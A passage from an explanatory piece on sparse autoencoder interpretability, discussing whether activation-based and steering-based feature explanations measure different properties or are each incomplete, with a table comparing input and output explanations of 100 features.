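One design, TopK, still had a τ of 0.47 after selection. This was the only clear relation among 14 subgroups, so it may be due to chance. In the paper's first version, Wang and colleagues instead correlated interpretability with the percentage improvement from selection and got −0.07. That measure divides by the original steering score, which tends to be higher for interpretable autoencoders, so the correlation is biased towards negative values.

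The steering score also depends on the explanation, because the judge checks the answers for the concept that the explanation names. The explainer inferred that concept from activating texts. If the "reputation" feature had an explanation about product reviews, it would get a low steering score even if every answer were full of words about reputation.

### Different properties or an incomplete explanation?

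Input and output scores may measure different properties, in which case there is no reason to expect them to agree. An explanation of when a feature is active doesn't describe the feature's effect, so failing a test of that effect doesn't make the explanation wrong. The LessWrong post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* extends this idea and proposes four kinds of feature: input, output, cross and obscure. On this view, the "reputation" feature has a low detection score because detection is the wrong kind of test for it.

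Gur-Arieh and colleagues defend the other reading, that an explanation is incomplete if it covers only one side. They describe a feature that is active on texts about competition in business and finance and promotes the concept of war. Each half is accurate, but only together do they suggest what the feature is for, which is phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The team also compared input and output explanations of 100 features by hand, using only explanations that had passed both tests:

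| Relation between the two explanations | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different parts of one meaning, as with "trade war" | 23% |
| The output explanation is a more general version | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

For most of these features, the two sides belong to one recognisable concept. The first reading fits the last group best. The sample leaves out explanations that failed either test, so unrelated pairs may be more common among features in general.

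The combined explanations also support the second reading, since the best of them beat every single source on both tests. But a more complete explanation doesn't always score higher. In the MLP layers, joining the three explanations lowered the pass rate on the input test from 50.4% to 31.6%, probably because some test sentences were then about words that the feature promotes but doesn't respond to. Parkhamchuk and Payne's expert had the same problem in detection with an explanation about the next word. An explanation that covers both what a feature responds to and what it promotes should therefore label the two parts, so that each test can use the relevant one.

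Someone who uses a feature as a detector needs to know only what activates it, and can accept an explanation that fails every output test. The same explanation could be useless for steering, which requires knowing how changing the feature affects the model's output.

An explanation can fail an output test even if it is complete. The feature may have been amplified too little or too much, or it may have no effect that can be put into words. To help distinguish these cases, a second explanation based on the feature's output can be tested on the same generated texts. If the second explanation passes and the first fails, the feature has an effect that the first leaves out. If both fail, the problem may be the intervention or the judge.
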